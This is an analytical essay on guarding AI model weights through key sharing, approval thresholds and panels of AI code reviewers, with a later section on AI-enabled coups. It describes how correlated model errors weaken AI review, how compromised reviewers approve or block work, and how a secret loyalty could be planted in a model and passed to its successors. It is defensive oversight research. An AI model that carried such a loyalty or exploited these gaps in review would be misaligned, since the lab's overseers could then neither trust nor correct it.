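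ICANN kept the internet's signatures valid, but for that one day its staff had physical control of everything the officers were supposed to control. The main remaining protection was that the officers and the public were watching. A lab should decide before an emergency how far it will relax its own rules, since an adversary might create the emergency.

A lab could hold a ceremony for rare decisions that would let somebody take the weights, though it couldn't hold one every time a model starts. These decisions include approving new software for the serving machines, raising the limit on outgoing data, and sending a copy of the weights to another company. The lab wouldn't want to stream the ceremony, but outside evaluators could attend and keep their own record.

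### New shares for the same key

Over the years, key holders resign, lose their cards and may become corrupt. Replacing the key each time takes a lot of work. ICANN delayed its first replacement of the DNS root key by a year, to October 2018, because it feared that many computers weren't ready for the new one. A lab that replaced its key would have to re-encrypt every stored copy of its weights, and anyone with the old key could still open a forgotten backup.

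In 1995, Amir Herzberg and colleagues showed how to replace the shares without changing the key. Their method applies regular renewal, which could also protect a board, to secrets. The holders add a second random line that equals zero at x = 0, where the first line equals the secret. If the second line is 3x, they add 3, 6 and 9 to their shares, modulo 11.

| Holder | Old share | Added | New share |
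|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Second | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The new shares are on the line 7 + 8x, so the secret is still 7. But a thief who stole the first holder's old share and the second holder's new one would have 1 and 1, which gives a slope of 0 and the wrong secret, 1. To steal the key, a thief now has to get two shares between one renewal and the next. Each holder contributes part of the added line, so nobody knows all of it.

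Renewing the shares works only if the holders destroy their old ones. It does not help if an adversary has already collected enough shares in one period to reconstruct the secret.

### Counting the people at each point

A hypothetical lab encrypts its stored weights, splits the key among five people so that any three, but no fewer, can use it, and requires two administrators to approve access to the serving machines.

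| Way to take the weights | People who must be compromised |
|---|---|
| Unlock a stored copy | 3 key holders, plus someone who can reach the encrypted files |
| Read the weights from a serving machine | 2 administrators |
| Use an emergency account or change the list of approvers | 1 administrator, if the lab allows this |
| Tamper with the hardware | 1 employee of a supplier, plus someone who can get the data out |
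| Order an export | 1 executive, if staff obey |

The three-person threshold makes the first way the hardest, so an adversary will choose another. Raising the threshold to four out of five would not make theft harder. The lab should first require a second person for emergency accounts and for changes to the list of approvers, and raise an alarm whenever anyone uses an emergency account.

Hardware suppliers are harder to guard against because a lab can't supervise their staff. But it can use different manufacturers for its processors and for the devices that limit outgoing data. An adversary who corrupted the processor manufacturer would then still have to get past the other company's equipment.

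An executive's order is the easiest way to take the weights if everybody else is honest but obedient. An order to export a copy may look routine, because labs sometimes have good reasons to send weights elsewhere, such as opening a new data centre. Dividing the key among five people doesn't help if they all report to the chief executive, who could order three of them to take part.

Suppose instead that two of the five holders work outside the company and the lab requires four approvals for an export. The three employees then need at least one outsider to agree. The two outsiders could block an export together, but a delay usually does less harm than a wrongful copy. To keep them from also blocking an urgent recovery, the lab could let the three employees restore a backup, but only to machines already on an approved list.

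Requiring key holders, including outsiders, to approve exports jointly protects the weights only if the serving machines enforce the requirement. If the chief executive can tell two administrators to copy the weights from the machines' memory, the outsiders' approval is irrelevant. The machines would have to block any export without the holders' joint signature, and the administrators would have to be unable to install software that bypasses the block. The lab would then need to choose the holders who sign the software as carefully as those who guard the key.

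## What changes when AI systems do the reviewing?

The people who sign a lab's software rely on somebody having read it. AI systems now write most of the code at Anthropic, and increasingly they read it too.

In January, Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). Measured figures are lower but rising. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. By September the share was over 90%, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), which cites the company's share-sale filing. Claude is also moving into research, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). These figures all describe Anthropic, and other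 labs may rely on AI more or less.

People can't read this much code. The same filing says that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing a colleague's code in 2024 would now need over 45 hours to review each day's work at the same speed. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. The problem extends beyond AI labs. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI agents made code review a bottleneck, with longer reviews and more changes sent back.

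Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed code change, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. An AI reviewer is an overseer if its refusal can stop a change. But if Claude also wrote the change, a rule that requires both an author and a reviewer may provide only one independent judgement. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) cites research showing that language models favour their own work when they judge it.

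### How many votes is a panel of models worth?

A lab could ask several different models to review each change. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much this helps. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it.

If k judges make errors with an average correlation of r, their votes carry about as much information as

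k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. When r is 0, nine judges are worth nine votes, and when r is 1 they are worth one. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine worth 2.18 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member at 71.8%. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

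Choosing models from different companies didn't make their errors independent. A panel with one judge from each model family was worth 1.93 independent votes, and the two models with the most similar errors were Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Ten people were worth roughly 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on these tasks, though the comparison may favour people because other people's answers defined what was correct.

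Models also tend to make the same errors in tests on other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Better models may not fix this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more correlated errors.

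Average correlations can also hide the worst case, in which every reviewer fails at once. Suppose three reviewers are each wrong half the time, and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is zero. All three might be wrong together a quarter of the time, with exactly one wrong otherwise. Or exactly two might be wrong three-quarters of the time, with none wrong otherwise, so that the three are never all wrong at once.

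*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found this kind of gap in practice. On a mathematics test, 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% that their pairwise correlations predicted. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%.

None of these tests involved reviewing code or a safety report, and some used models that are now old. Code is also easier to check than a forecast, because a reviewer can run it. A lab would have to measure its own panel, and it shouldn't assume that nine models give it nine independent votes.

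### Running models as a Byzantine group

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose applying the 3f + 1 rule to AI models, so that four could tolerate one that is faulty or malicious.

All four models receive the same input and work in isolation, so a faulty one can't tamper with the others. One proposes an answer, the others check it, and they exchange votes. The system acts only after three of the four agree. If the proposing model is faulty, another takes over. A supervisor can restart or replace a model that the others keep outvoting.

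This would stop a single hijacked model from acting alone, but it would take roughly four times the computing power. Four copies of one model also share their weights and training, so they can all make the same mistake while following every rule. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge this and recommend using models with different designs, training data and suppliers. They cite the Space Shuttle, which had four main computers running the same software and a fifth running an independently written backup program. They also concede that the models could "consistently agree on a bad decision" if most of them share a flawed objective.

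The voting rule can also overrule a model that is right. In their own example, four of a self-driving car's modules identify an object on the road as a plastic bag and one identifies it as a person. The car drives on, which is correct because the object is a bag. If it were a person, the vote would have overruled the only module that was right. Replacing models that are often outvoted could therefore remove the ones that detect what the others miss. A lab should find out which models were right before it treats disagreement as a fault.

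### Obeying the protocol and being right

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) gave this weakness its name. In its example, several AI reviewers consider a request to let an account change a live system that it could previously only read. Each reviewer honestly follows the rules by proving its identity, examining the same evidence, signing one vote and replying on time. Enough of them approve the request, but the decision is wrong because the new permission breaks a security boundary.

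He and Yu use "honest" to mean that a reviewer follows the voting protocol, which says nothing about whether its judgement is correct. Their model drops the usual assumption that uncompromised reviewers judge correctly, and adds two numbers. Let e be the most uncompromised reviewers who would mistakenly approve a bad proposal, and u the most who would fail to approve a good one, leaving aside cases rarer than some agreed level. With n reviewers, f of them compromised, the number of approvals q must satisfy

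q > f + e and q ≤ n − f − u.

The condition for preventing contradictory decisions, 2q − n > f, stays the same because a mistaken reviewer still signs only one of two conflicting decisions.

He and Yu illustrate the effect with invented numbers for seven reviewers, one of them compromised.

| Panel | Mistaken approvals (e) | Missing approvals (u) | Fewest votes that are safe | Most votes a good proposal can count on |
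|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven copies of one model | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Models from three families | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

No threshold works for the seven copies, and only a threshold of five works for the mixed panel. The 5-of-7 rule prevents wrongful approval with up to four compromised reviewers, but with only up to two if two honest reviewers also make mistakes.

He and Yu show that counting votes can never prove a decision is right, because the same votes could support a good proposal or a bad one. A lab also needs something else, such as a program that tests the change, independent evidence, or a measured limit on how often reviewers err together.

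*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) takes the last approach and selects reviewers by how strongly their past failures correlate. This is better than trusting brand names, but pairwise correlations don't determine how often a whole quorum fails. A lab should instead test the full panel on proposals it knows are bad and count the approvals each one gets. Even then, 300 such tests without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on similar proposals is below about 1%. An adversary could also submit a proposal unlike any of the tests. He and Yu suggest repeating the measurements about every 30 days, and whenever a model changes.

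### Five reviewers, some of them compromised

Prifti and colleagues simulated what happens when some AI reviewers ignore the evidence altogether. Each panel had five reviewers, of whom zero to five were compromised. The honest ones judged correctly 70% of the time. A reviewer could pass a piece of work, give a warning or block it. A single block stopped the work under every voting rule.

In the first test, the compromised reviewers passed everything.

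| Passes needed out of 5 | Wrongful approval rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% with one compromised |
| 3 | 2.2% with two compromised |
| 4 | 1.2% with two compromised |
| 5 | Below 1% with two compromised, 2.2% with three, 14.8% with four, 100% with five |

Even the weakest rule did fairly well with one compromised reviewer, because any of the four honest ones could still block bad work. No rule let through more than a third of it until most of the panel was compromised.

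These rates depend on honest reviewers making mistakes independently. With four reviewers compromised under the unanimous rule, the one remaining honest reviewer wrongly passed bad work 14.8% of the time. With three compromised, both honest reviewers had to make that mistake for bad work to pass, and 14.8% of 14.8% is 2.2%. If the two were copies that always made the same mistakes, the rate would have stayed at 14.8%.

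Prifti and colleagues give a formula for the cases in between. If each of K reviewers misses a problem with probability p, and their errors have correlation r, the chance that all of them miss it is

pᴷ + r(p − pᴷ).

If three reviewers each miss 20% of problems and their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss a given problem is 0.8%. The correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured raises this chance to 8.3%, and adding two more reviewers would lower it only to 7.8%.

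In the second test, the compromised reviewers blocked everything. A single one could stop all work under every rule, because nobody on the panel could override a block. Prifti and colleagues defend this design by arguing that a false block is visible, while a false approval may go unnoticed. A block goes to a person, and the log records which reviewer raised it and why. The lab can also remove a reviewer's power to block while it investigates. But people need time to settle each case, and human attention is already what limits output at Anthropic.

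### When a lab needs fewer people

An AI workforce also weakens a check that exists outside formal voting rules, which is people's ability to refuse to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials. If AI systems can do that work, a leader needs far fewer people. The argument applies to governments and to AI companies, whose leaders would be among the first to have such a workforce.

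Suppose an illegitimate project needs 300 engineers, each with an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 95%. If AI systems do most of the work and only five engineers are involved, that chance falls to about 5%.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also warn of secret loyalties. Someone with enough access could train a model to appear to serve everyone while advancing one person's interests. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Such a loyalty would be a common-cause compromise of every reviewer based on the model.

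A lab could train its models to refuse illegal orders, and a model has no salary or family for an adversary to threaten. But copies of a model tend to refuse or comply together, and someone who controls its training may be able to remove the refusal. Changing one set of weights might be enough to get the help of 300 copies, while an adversary would have to win over 300 engineers individually.

Planting a loyalty in a large model unnoticed would be hard while people still do most of the work, because many people are involved in training and testers might find the loyalty afterwards. It would become easier as AI systems write and review the training code, because fewer employees would see the change. Independent audits of training data and finished models would help make up for this, as long as the person under suspicion doesn't choose the auditors.

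A different objection is that staff cooperation isn't always a good check. With an AI workforce, OpenAI's board could have kept the company running when employees threatened to leave in 2023. The same workforce could also let a chief executive ignore both the board and the staff. Whether the board or the chief executive gains power depends on who can instruct, retrain and switch off the AI systems, so a lab should assign those powers as carefully as it assigns board votes.

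### Designing around shared judgement

A lab should count all reviewers that run on the same model as one vote, and assume that anyone who can single-handedly change that model or its instructions controls that vote. Such changes should need approval from people outside the team whose work the model reviews, so that the team cannot weaken its own reviewer.

Adding a model from another developer helps more against sabotage than against honest error. Kohli found that models from different families shared nearly as many errors as models from the same family. But an engineer who planted a loyalty in one lab's model would normally have no access to a competitor's. The lab could avoid showing its code to a competitor by running a model with published weights on its own machines.

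Software should enforce the approval rule, because an instruction to an AI agent may have little effect. Prifti and colleagues gave a coding agent 191 real bugs to fix. Its success rate was 50.3% whether or not it was told to make the smallest change that worked. When a separate program checked each fix and sent back those that broke the rule, the rate rose to 67.0%. The rule concerned coding style rather than safety, so this is only indirect evidence.

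When AI systems do the reviewing, people still have to decide which changes to read themselves. If they read a random 5% of changes, they have a 92% chance of reading at least one harmful change from an attack that needs 50, but only a 5% chance if the attack needs just one. Random checks therefore suit routine code. People should read every change that affects who can approve things, who can access the weights, or how the AI reviewers work.
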